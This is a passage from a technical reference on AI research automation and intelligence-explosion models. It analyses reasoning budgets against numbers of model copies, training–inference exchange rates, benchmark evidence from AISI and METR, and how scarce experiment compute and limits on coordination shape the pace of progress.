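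A budget term with diminishing returns raises the speed of progress but does not change r unless better software shifts the curve. In Forethought's simulation, doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion twice as fast and doubles its peak pace, which implies that a 12% gain would shorten every stage by about a tenth. Forethought's range for the initial speed-up from full automation is 2 to 32, so a 12% uncertainty would be negligible by comparison.

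A higher r changes both how far the process goes and how long it takes. Forethought assumes that software has a ceiling and that r falls by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, counted in doublings, and if it starts at 1.8, it does so after 44%. These shares follow from Forethought's assumption, but Forethought does not report them.

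The value of 1.8 holds only if quality keeps rising by the same proportion with every doubling of software. Quality might instead rise by a fixed amount each time. If the factor were 1 + 0.3 × ln A instead of A^0.3, r would start at 1.8 and fall to about 1.4 after ten doublings, gradually approaching 1.2. Ord describes how an equation of this type behaves when λ and β are equal, so that copies alone would produce steady exponential growth. Software then grows faster than any exponential, with an exponent that grows exponentially, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. A small change in how software affects quality can therefore change the kind of growth a model predicts.

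Placing quality inside E also weakens the effect of a shift. The research input would grow as A^(0.6 × 1.3), and r would be 1.56 instead of 1.8. Tadepalli's model has this form. One of his two conditions for an explosion is that λη/β exceeds 1, where η (eta) is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology raises research output per unit of compute. A shift of A^0.3 in quality would raise η from 1 to 1.3. His other condition concerns how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

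### Counting a shift as extra copies

Modellers who convert everything into copies have a good defence if they measure software by the compute a developer needs for research work of a fixed quality. Doubling A halves the compute needed for each token, and in the last of the four examples it also makes the work 1.23 times as good. The developer could give up that improvement and cut the budget instead. Near the best budget the elasticity of q is 0.6, so quality falls by 0.6% for each 1% off the budget, and the developer can cut the budget by a factor of about 1.41 before quality returns to its old level. The compute needed for work of the old quality therefore falls by a factor of 2 × 1.41, or about 2.8.

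Using all of that to run more copies multiplies the research input by 2.8^0.6, or 1.87. Keeping the reasoning budget the same and getting better work from each copy multiplies it by 2^0.6 × 1.23, which is also 1.87. The results match because, at the best budget, a little more compute raises the research input by the same amount whether it goes to more copies or more reasoning.

A model without a quality term can therefore still give the right value of r if the developer is close to its best budget and the modeller measures efficiency at a fixed quality of research. Measuring the cost per token instead would miss the shift and give an r of 1.2 instead of 1.8. Adding a quality term to an efficiency measure that already holds quality fixed would count the shift twice. Like other conversions into copies, this one is safe only for small steps, because after enough software progress there may be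 no smaller budget that brings the work back to the old standard.

Some uses of software gains do change how progress accelerates. In a variant of Forethought's simulation, the developer uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs so that they don't become the bottleneck. Forethought assumes that this takes one doubling of software each time the pace of progress doubles. By its rough median estimate, the pace doubles after every five doublings of software, and shorter training raises that to six. The software needed for this keeps growing with the pace of progress, whereas a fixed reasoning budget of 1.95 halves the developer's copies once. Even so, the forecasts hardly changed. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 57% when the simulation included this use of software gains and 56% when it didn't.

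### Longer reasoning or more attempts

So far b has covered two uses of compute. A researcher can reason for longer, or the developer can have several copies attempt the same problem and keep the best result. Both multiply the compute per problem, but the research effort gives up something different for each.

A language model generates its reasoning one token at a time, so an AI researcher that uses twice as many tokens on a problem takes about twice as long. The developer still has as many researchers as before, but each works at half the speed. If the extra tokens go to parallel attempts at the same problem instead, each copy keeps its speed but the workforce covers fewer separate problems.

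Forethought's exponents, 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for additional copies, put a price on each. Let l be the factor by which each researcher lengthens its reasoning, and m the number of attempts at each problem, so that b = l × m. The research effort then changes by

q(l, m)^μ / (l^0.5 × m^0.3)

Here q depends on both the length of reasoning and the number of attempts. By the same argument as before, longer reasoning is worthwhile only while μ times the elasticity of q with respect to length exceeds 0.5, and extra attempts only while μ times the elasticity with respect to attempts exceeds 0.3. With μ = 1, doubling the length of reasoning has to make the work at least 1.41 times as good, and doubling the number of attempts has to make it at least 1.23 times as good.

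In Forethought's starting point, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 systems that think 30 times as fast. If the company uses all of that speed for longer reasoning, each system thinks 30 times as long about each problem and finishes at a person's pace. Progress then slows by a factor of 5.5 unless better work makes up for it. If the company instead assigns each group of 30 systems to one problem and keeps the best result, better work has to make up for a factor of 2.8.

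On the logarithmic curve, the best budget for longer reasoning alone is about 2.7 times the standard compute, which makes progress 21% faster. For parallel attempts alone, the best number is about ten, which makes progress 66% faster. If a developer did both and the improvements in quality multiplied, each problem would get 28 times the standard compute and research would go twice as fast. Assuming that the improvements multiply is generous, because extra attempts probably add less when the researcher has already thought for longer.

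Longer reasoning and extra attempts are unlikely to follow the same curve. A long chain of reasoning can build on its own earlier steps, which separate attempts can't do. Extra attempts help only if the developer can tell which result is best, and the effort of checking them limits how far q can rise. That limit matters little for problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, but it could remove most of the gain from extra attempts at choosing a research direction.

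The comparison also assumes a value for μ. A researcher whose work is twice as good might be worth about as much as one who works twice as fast, in which case quality should have the same exponent as speed, 0.5. Longer reasoning would then be worthwhile only while its elasticity was above 1, so a developer would rarely want its researchers to think for longer. Extra attempts would be worthwhile only while their elasticity was above 0.6.

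However, speed may be less valuable than an exponent of 0.5 suggests. Trammell points out that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and that extra compute cannot shorten this sequence. A researcher who would otherwise be idle during a three-day experiment can spend that time reasoning about its possible results. This uses inference compute but does not delay the next experiment.

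## How much quality does a larger reasoning budget buy?

The board game Hex gives an unusually clean picture of a quality curve. Two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones (not Charles Jones, whose equation takeoff models use) trained about 200 AI systems to play Hex. Each system chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. On a nine-by-nine board, Andy Jones took trained systems and varied the search from 1 position to 512. A longer search spends more inference compute on the same move with the same model, so it corresponds directly to a larger b.

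In board games, playing strength follows an S-curve as the search grows, levelling off once play is close to perfect. Search can also replace training. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a result in which ten times the training compute cuts the search needed for the same strength about 15-fold. This trade-off ends when the search has shrunk to a single position.

Andy Jones measures strength by Elo rating. On the steep part of the curve, ten times the training compute adds about 500 points, and so does 15 times the search compute. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in a single game, so 500 points mean about 18 to 1. The odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise roughly in proportion to search compute. As with Ord's chess programs, the shape of the curve changes with the scale, and the same results look logarithmic when plotted in Elo. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) gives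 the general rule that if Elo grows with the logarithm of compute, the underlying playing strength follows a power law. Whether q(b) is a logarithm or a power law therefore depends on the scale chosen for quality.

Andy Jones noticed that a system with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of its games. The same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the player with the highest number won. Extra compute would help a researcher in the same way if they could generate ideas easily and recognise the best one immediately, but recognising the best idea is usually much of the work.

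### Exchange rates between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked for the same substitution elsewhere. Working at Epoch AI, they collected published results for several techniques, fitted a curve to each, and read off how much extra inference compute makes up for a given loss of training compute. They also repeated and extended the Hex experiments. Their summary gives the largest trade that each technique allows, in powers of ten, which come to roughly these multiples:

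| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Search more positions (Hex) | 40× | 40× |
| Delete a model's least important weights and retrain it | 10× | 10× |
| Make many attempts, with cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Make many attempts, with expensive checking | 10× | 28× |

The techniques that shrink a model can only save inference compute by using more training compute. Search and repeated attempts do the opposite, using more inference compute to save training compute, which corresponds to raising b. For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expect that a developer can cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

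The last two rows come from AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. More attempts keep helping when a computer can test every one. But if the system may submit only ten, it doesn't always choose its best attempts, and accuracy levels off after about a 28-fold increase in attempts. Most AI research is closer to the case with limited submissions.

Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the millionfold figure because they got it by extending their curve over twice the range of the data, and because accuracy on an easier set of mathematics problems levelled off even with unlimited checking. The gain from combining techniques is smaller than the sum of their separate gains, since many of them work in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save at most 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

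The survey has almost nothing on chain of thought, the technique closest to what reasoning models do now. Villalobos and Atkinson found too little data on how its benefits grow with compute, and in 2023 users could mostly only switch it on or off. The best example they found was a system that searches over lines of reasoning. Its accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of steps it explored.

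### From exchange rates to γ

Cunningham and colleagues use this survey to estimate γ, the exponent on capability in their expression for effective AI labour, K × C^γ. They define capability, C, as e^ECI, where the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score derived from many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, 1% more training compute goes with a C about 6.5% higher, so ten times the training compute corresponds to about 15 more points on the index.

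They report that the survey implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3, without showing the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If ten times the training compute is worth 10 to 100 times the inference compute, then 1% more training compute is worth 1% to 2% more inference compute. It also raises C^γ by 6.5γ%. Setting the two equal gives

6.5 × γ = 1 to 2

so γ is between 0.15 and 0.31. One extra point on the index is then worth as much as 16% to 35% more inference compute. The value of γ depends on the choice of e^ECI as the scale for capability, but the product 6.5γ does not.

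Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is out of date and that it is a ratio of figures from two studies, which used different tasks and different generations of models.

The range also depends on whether training compute replaces inference compute or the reverse. Villalobos and Atkinson expect that cutting inference compute at least tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If the cut is exactly tenfold, 1% more training compute is equivalent to only 0.5% to 1% more inference compute, and γ falls to between 0.08 and 0.15. A developer that uses a better model to run more copies is replacing inference compute with training compute in this way. If its researchers already reason at length, it can also shorten their reasoning, and then the higher range may apply.

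A later check on language models also gives a low value. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute need 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000. MIRI reports this as a 25-fold gap (1.4 powers of ten), but its token counts give about 14-fold. Both are consistent with the 2023 range.

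However, a smaller model also uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute needed to run a model once grows with the square root of its training compute, so the smaller model would use about a third as much per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then need only about 4.5 times the compute, and γ would be about 0.1. This is a rough illustration from one benchmark, but it suggests that 0.15 to 0.3 could be too high.

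### More compute on one task, or more copies?

Villalobos and Atkinson measured the effect of extra compute on a single task. In the expression K × C^γ, extra compute adds researchers, who work on different tasks. Cunningham and colleagues treat these two uses of compute as equivalent but do not defend that assumption.

The step is exact if, at every budget, a better model does as well as the old model did with ten times as much. The developer can then cut every budget tenfold and run ten times as many researchers, as in the earlier conversion of better work into copies. But a search can't examine fewer than one position, and a researcher that already makes a single short attempt at each problem has no budget left to cut.

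The formula can be badly wrong if the developer keeps the budgets the same and uses the gain to get better work. With λ = 0.6 and μ = 1, running ten times as many copies multiplies the research input by 10^0.6, or about 4. If quality follows the shallow curve b^0.3, raising quality to the level that used to require a tenfold budget multiplies the research input by only 10^0.3, or about 2.

The expression also doesn't help in choosing a reasoning budget. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much inference compute on each task and runs a tenth as many copies. The survey's exchange rate converts the extra reasoning into extra training, which raises C. Because γ comes from the same exchange rate, C^γ rises tenfold and cancels the loss of copies. The formula therefore assumes that q(b) = b, so two thousand researchers who reason at enormous length would do as much as 20 million who reason briefly.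 That can't be right over such a range, because for tasks whose answers take a lot of resources to check, extra reasoning stops substituting for training after about a 28-fold increase.

### One model, many budgets

Reasoning models made direct measurement much easier, because users can run the same model at several reasoning settings. On the overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, Grok 4.7 scored 42 at its low setting and 46 at both high and xhigh, so the tests detected no further benefit beyond high. Such an index is a poor guide to q(b), because a 4-point gain could mean a slightly better researcher or a much better one.

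The broadest experiment comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. It varied the total number of tokens a model could use on each task, not the reasoning setting. The limits were 5 to 30 million tokens in the main experiments and up to 100 million in cybersecurity, far above the usual allowance. A model could submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. In one version the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it got no feedback.

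Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token limits on the hardest mathematics, expert knowledge and work in a computer terminal. Every model levelled off within the usual limit on HealthBench, which uses medical conversations. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, though the academic test stopped at 5 million tokens.

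The fastest-rising curves come from tests in which the model is told at once when an answer is wrong and stops at its first correct one. More attempts can then never lower its score, and lucky guesses count. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. An AI researcher seldom gets such feedback without running an experiment.

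McFadyen and colleagues capped each model call at 16,000 reasoning tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. Beyond that point, longer reasoning in a single call apparently makes the answers worse, although more calls and more attempts still improve the score. Spreading the tokens over parallel attempts worked best when the model answered questions without tools. It worked worst on tasks where the model acts on a computer and each step builds on the last, as it does in most AI research.

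Other studies of repeated attempts also find that the gains depend on checking the answers. A review of capability measures by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, quotes a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues. They found that the share of problems solved often grew with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over a 10,000-fold range. When answers could not be checked automatically, the usual ways of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Growth can be slow even with checking. AlphaCode solved over 15% of its problems with 1,000 attempts each, and over 30% with a million.

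### Why a score is not yet q

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, but q(b) has no such limit. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five and a computer can check the answer. The chance of at least one success is 89% with ten independent attempts and 99% with twenty. Measured by the success rate, ten attempts are 4.5 times as good as one, and further attempts add little because the rate levels off near 100%. For cases where reliability matters most, METR suggests counting the "nines" in the success rate, so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two. On that scale, quality rises in proportion to the number of attempts, so ten attempts are ten times as good as one and twenty are twenty times as good.

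q measures how much better work speeds up progress, so the right scale depends on what the work is for. If a failed experiment wastes only its own compute, the success rate is the right scale, because a researcher's value is proportional to the share of experiments that succeed. For a researcher who starts with a success rate of one in five, q then can't rise more than fivefold unless the successes also become larger. If one mistake ruins a month-long, many-step project, counting nines of reliability is closer to right.

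AISI prefers to measure cybersecurity ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a given probability. At 80% success, the best models' horizon rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when their budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. That is a sevenfold gain from 20 times the compute, or an exponent of about 0.65. The next table converts the other measurements to exponents in the same way. Each exponent would equal ε, the elasticity of quality, if the measure in the second column were the right scale for q.

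| Source | Measure | Increase in compute | Gain | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Jones, Hex | odds of winning | 15× | 18× | 1.1 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | time horizon | 20× | 7× | 0.65 |
| AISI, software engineering | success rate | 10× | 1.25× | 0.1 |
| AlphaCode | success rate | 1,000× | 2× | 0.1 |

These figures are rough conversions of published numbers. The third row assumes that AISI's 25% is a relative gain, and the exponent is higher if it means percentage points. Under the research equation, a larger budget is worthwhile while μ × ε is above λ. With λ = 0.6 and μ = 1, more reasoning would be worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the last two. Much of the spread in exponents comes from the scale used to measure quality. Success rates give low exponents, partly because every benchmark contains some tasks that a model solves at any budget and some that it solves at none.

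The time horizon, which looks like the best candidate for measuring quality, reflects both better work and more work. A 14-hour task contains about seven times as much work as a 2-hour one, so a model would need about seven times the tokens even if it thought no harder about each step. AISI's results support this, since tokens rise with human time even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. The reasoning budget b is compute per unit of work, so on this view it rose by about three times in the cybersecurity tests, not 20 times, and the increase let the model finish longer tasks at the same reliability.

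Even that correction is uncertain. AISI fits a power law between a task's human time and the tokens it needs, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so tokens grow at most in proportion to human time. But its rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work and millions for an hour imply a much steeper rise.

AISI's results are more informative about how the curve moves as models improve. Over the same range of budgets, one slightly older model's horizon grew sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while the best models' horizons grew sevenfold. The best models' horizons were 3 times as long as the older model's at the small budget and 3.5 times as long at the large one. This is close to the case in which better software multiplies quality by the same factor at every budget, which raises the feedback parameter. However, the factor seems to grow somewhat with the budget.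 Across all the models of the past year, AISI estimates that the frontier rises about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In earlier tests with the company Irregular, AISI found that the best models since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than cybersecurity evaluations normally allow.

McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the gains between generations to the ability to do harder tasks and to greater reliability, rather than to lower token use on the same tasks. This matters for γ because the formula counts only the compute a better model saves on work the old model could already do, and leaves out work the old model could not do at any budget.

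### A research task with a varied budget

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) comes closest to measuring q(b) on AI research. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR gave six AI agents the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days. It then re-ran their solutions, because random variation in training times had made the agents look better than they were. In the re-runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement, Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1%. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that people need roughly $2,500 of labour to achieve a 1% improvement.

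METR describes the newer models' progress as roughly logarithmic into the thousands of dollars, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe the same results as a plateau in the low thousands. METR's figures can reconcile the two descriptions. METR reports the spending at which each agent falls behind people under three assumptions about the cost of human work, and each of these amounts gives a point on the agent's curve of improvement against spending. Opus 4.8 had improved the result by 0.12% at $120, 1.3% at $3,300, and a little over 1.4% by the end of the run. Its improvement grew as spending raised to a power of about 0.7 up to $3,300, and below 0.1 after that. GPT-5.5 follows a similar path and is almost flat after $2,300. These exponents are only approximate because they come from single runs that improve in steps.

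These runs mostly varied the number of experiments. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to 32 processors and, METR suspects, used them inefficiently. The plateau could mean that extra thought soon stops helping, or that the agents had run out of the kinds of improvement they know how to find. METR favours the second explanation, which would also limit the gains from running extra copies, because a second run would mostly find the same improvements. The tests also left out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

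A test of q(b) would have to give the same model the same number of experiments and vary only how long it reasons about each one. METR scored the finished training program, so we can't tell from its scores whether an agent that thinks longer chooses better experiments or predicts their results more accurately. Human researchers seem to be limited more by this kind of skill than by compute. One prolific NanoGPT contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and both contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If longer reasoning let an agent discard such ideas before testing them, q(b) could be much steeper for research than the contest suggests.

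## Does quality matter more when experiments and parallel work run short?

The research equation used so far leaves out two limits on adding researchers. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and doubling the workforce helps a crowded field less than a small one, whereas a constant λ gives every doubling the same effect. Both omissions make extra copies look more useful than they would be. Correcting them lowers the value of copies, but it raises the value of quality only if better researchers can get round these limits.

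### The ceiling that experiments set

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For research, it combines effective labour (E) with experiment compute (X):

F = [½ × E^ρ + ½ × X^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is the speed of software progress, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. All three quantities start at 1, and the two weights of 0.5 make labour and experiments equally important at the start. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the function becomes E^0.5 × X^0.5, the form Forethought uses in its simulation. When ρ is positive, labour and experiments are substitutes. When it is negative they are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Economists often quote σ = 1/(1 − ρ) instead, which is above 1 for substitutes and below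 1 for complements.

If researchers and experiment compute are complements, a fixed stock of experiment compute limits how fast progress can go. As E grows without limit, E^ρ approaches zero, and with X fixed at 1, the rate of progress approaches (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this limit is 2^5, so even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as at the start.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. Critics at Epoch AI had cited an estimate for American manufacturing of σ = 0.7, which gives a ρ of about −0.4. If that value held for AI research, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder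 to find.

Whitfill and Wu find that when σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, λ greater than β. When σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that each improvement made the next one easier to find. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

### Evidence from four AI companies

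Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace labour with compute, the more its compute per employee should rise in response, so the size of the increase gives σ.

In their first version, where the inputs are labour and raw compute, σ is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. In the second, the inputs are labour and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. A company that doubles both its research compute and the size of its training runs can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable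 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by applying the same ratio to every company and year, based on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs, which would mean research used more compute than training, although the two sources may define training differently.

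The fixed ratio weakens the second version most. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so a fixed ratio makes it the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The method also calculates research compute from training compute and then uses training compute to explain research compute, which must account for part of the very close fit.

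The first estimate is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold at which an explosion becomes plausible, though only by about one standard error.

### Why compute might matter less

Before this study, Davidson argued that economists' estimates overstate the problem for AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Estimates of how easily labour can substitute for capital also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workers without adding machines will be crowded at first, but its managers can later reorganise the work. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might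 reorganise research in days or weeks.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as designing better experiments or stopping unpromising ones early, he rejects a ceiling below 10 and doubts one below 30. That puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement about the conclusion rather than independent evidence, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

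His best argument is that software progress makes experiments cheaper as well as researchers. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. When A multiplies both inputs, the function gives

[½ × (A × E)^ρ + ½ × (A × X)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A × F

whatever the value of ρ, so there is no ceiling at all.

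The argument fails if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, as the second version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate assumes. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed. One commenter on his post answered that the number of experiments may not have fallen within a single company. A company that devotes half its training compute to tests at a thousandth of full scale can run 500 of them, however large its models become.

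Another commenter pointed out that the CES function is symmetrical, so scarce labour should also have held back progress. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight powers of ten in 13 years, while human labour at the frontier grew by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, extra chips would have become nearly useless, and companies would have moved their budgets towards staff as chips got cheaper. Davidson found this argument compelling against the version that counts raw compute, but less so against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

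Davidson concludes that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference. With 900 times the labour, the increase Forethought takes as the starting point of full automation, progress is 30 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 10.2 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Davidson is cautious in his own forecast, giving a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute by five powers of ten within a year.

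Models that focus on other bottlenecks do not settle the dispute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli also uses a CES function, but the scarce input in his model is people to do the research tasks that AI can't yet do. Software sets off an explosion in 49% of his simulations, and he warns that the model leaves out limits on experiment compute.

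### Where quality enters

Suppose ρ is −0.2 and automation has multiplied labour by 900, so progress is 10.2 times as fast as before. If the researchers then become three times as good, the effect on progress depends on what they have become better at.

If the improvement is equivalent to extra labour, E rises from 900 to 2,700 and progress goes from 10.2 to 12.5 times the original speed. The gain is small because labour was already close to its ceiling of 32. If the researchers instead learn the same amount from a third of the compute, X rises from 1 to 3 and progress is 24 times as fast. If they choose experiments so well that each one is worth three times as much, the multiplier applies to all of F and progress is 30.6 times as fast. In the last two cases, the ceiling rises to 96.

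The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. These include 2.58, which is Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, and zero, which their second estimate can't be distinguished from. The calculations are original to this reference.

| σ (and ρ) | 900 times the labour | Quality tripled as extra labour | Quality tripled as extra experiments | Every experiment worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
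| 0 (−∞) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 4.8 | 5.1 | 13.3 | 14.5 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 10.2 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 30.6 |
| 1 (0) | 30 | 52 | 52 | 90 |
| 2.58 (0.61) | 298 | 883 | 305 | 893 |

When labour and compute are good substitutes, as in the last row, a modeller can safely count better researchers as more researchers, since the two methods give 883 and 893. When they are poor substitutes, this shortcut misses most of the gain, and at σ = 0 it misses all of it.

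Real improvements in quality would act partly as extra labour, partly as extra experiment compute, and partly as a multiplier on the laboratory's other work. A researcher who codes faster does the work of several slower ones, so coding speed counts as labour. Cleaner code also counts as labour when it saves debugging time, but it saves experiment compute too when it prevents a bug from ruining a training run. Stopping a hopeless run early, or finding a small test that predicts the result of a large one, is equivalent to having more chips. Choosing the right questions and drawing the right conclusions multiply the value of everything else the laboratory does. The forecasting model that succeeded *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, includes such a multiplier for research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

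A commenter on Davidson's post similarly argues that more labour speeds up experiments a little and allows more of them in parallel, with sharply diminishing returns, whereas smarter labour chooses better experiments and learns more from each. The commenter adds that researchers acquire taste by seeing the results of experiments, and that this taste goes out of date as a field advances. If so, a shortage of experiments would hold back taste as well. Davidson answers that AI copies can pool what they learn. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might take part in ten of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000.

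The best reasoning budget also depends on what the extra quality improves. At ρ = −0.2 and 900 times the labour, doubling the budget halves the number of copies and, before any gain in quality, slows progress from 10.2 to 8.8 times the original speed. If longer reasoning improves the choice of experiments, it makes up for this loss once the experiments are 16% more valuable. If it only makes each copy a better coder, each copy's work has to become twice as good, as it did when experiments were not scarce.

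Chips that run surplus copies could be used for experiments instead of longer reasoning. Suppose the developer has as many chips for inference as for experiments. Moving half of the inference chips to experiments would raise progress from 10.2 to 12.0 times the original speed. Longer reasoning with the same chips would have to make experiments 36% more valuable to match that. Scarce experiments strengthen the case for quality over copies, but they also strengthen the case for running more experiments. A model that fixes the division of chips in advance will therefore exaggerate the case for longer reasoning.

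### Limits on parallel work

Even with enough chips for every experiment, researchers could get in each other's way. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, imagines doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. In the standard research equation, however, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

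Trammell proposes an additional input, parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, then limits effective research effort. One example of the technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute. Better tools raise the limit on parallel work, but it is finite at any moment, and raising it takes research too.

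AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects that automation could cause a large one-time rise in the limit. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A group of today's AI models is much less varied in its thinking than a human team of the same size, although developers should eventually be able to make the models more varied.

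This matters for estimates of r, which modellers take from the record of human research. Trammell objects that the human workforce grew slowly enough for methods of coordination to keep up, so researchers were usually the bottleneck. The record therefore measures what an extra researcher contributes when researchers are scarce. A jump from a few thousand people to the 20 million automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate could go far beyond the conditions the record covers.

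History still rules something out. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research effort grew, there would be no explosion in Trammell's model either. If they improved faster, the outcome depends on how parallelization technology develops:

- If it improves at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, the conventional forecast holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technological frontier, progress explodes more slowly.
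- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured this well. In the NanoGPT tests, AI agents fell behind people as spending rose, which is consistent with a workforce that runs out of new ideas quickly, but METR (2026) expects that pattern to end at some point.

### A reasoning budget that grows with software

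When returns to copies fall as their number grows, the best reasoning budget no longer stays put. The derivation here is original to this reference. Let λ(N) be the percentage by which the research input rises when the developer runs 1% more copies, and suppose that it falls as N grows. By the same argument as before, the best budget is where

μ × ε = λ(N), with N = K × A / b

If software efficiency doubles and the developer keeps the reasoning budget per copy the same, the number of copies doubles and λ(N) falls, but the elasticity of quality, ε, doesn't change. Because ε is now larger than λ(N), the developer gains by running fewer copies that reason for longer, until the two are equal again. With a constant λ, the best budget on the logarithmic curve was always 1.95, but here it rises with every improvement in software.

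A simple formula shows how much. Let P be the number of researchers that current methods can coordinate, and replace N in the research input with

N / (1 + N/P)

This is close to N when there are few copies and approaches P when there are many, so it is a smooth version of Trammell's rule. If λ is 0.6 for small numbers of copies, λ(N) is 0.6 / (1 + N/P). The next table uses the logarithmic quality curve, q = 1 + ln b, with μ = 1. A research input of 1 is the most any number of copies could achieve at the standard budget.

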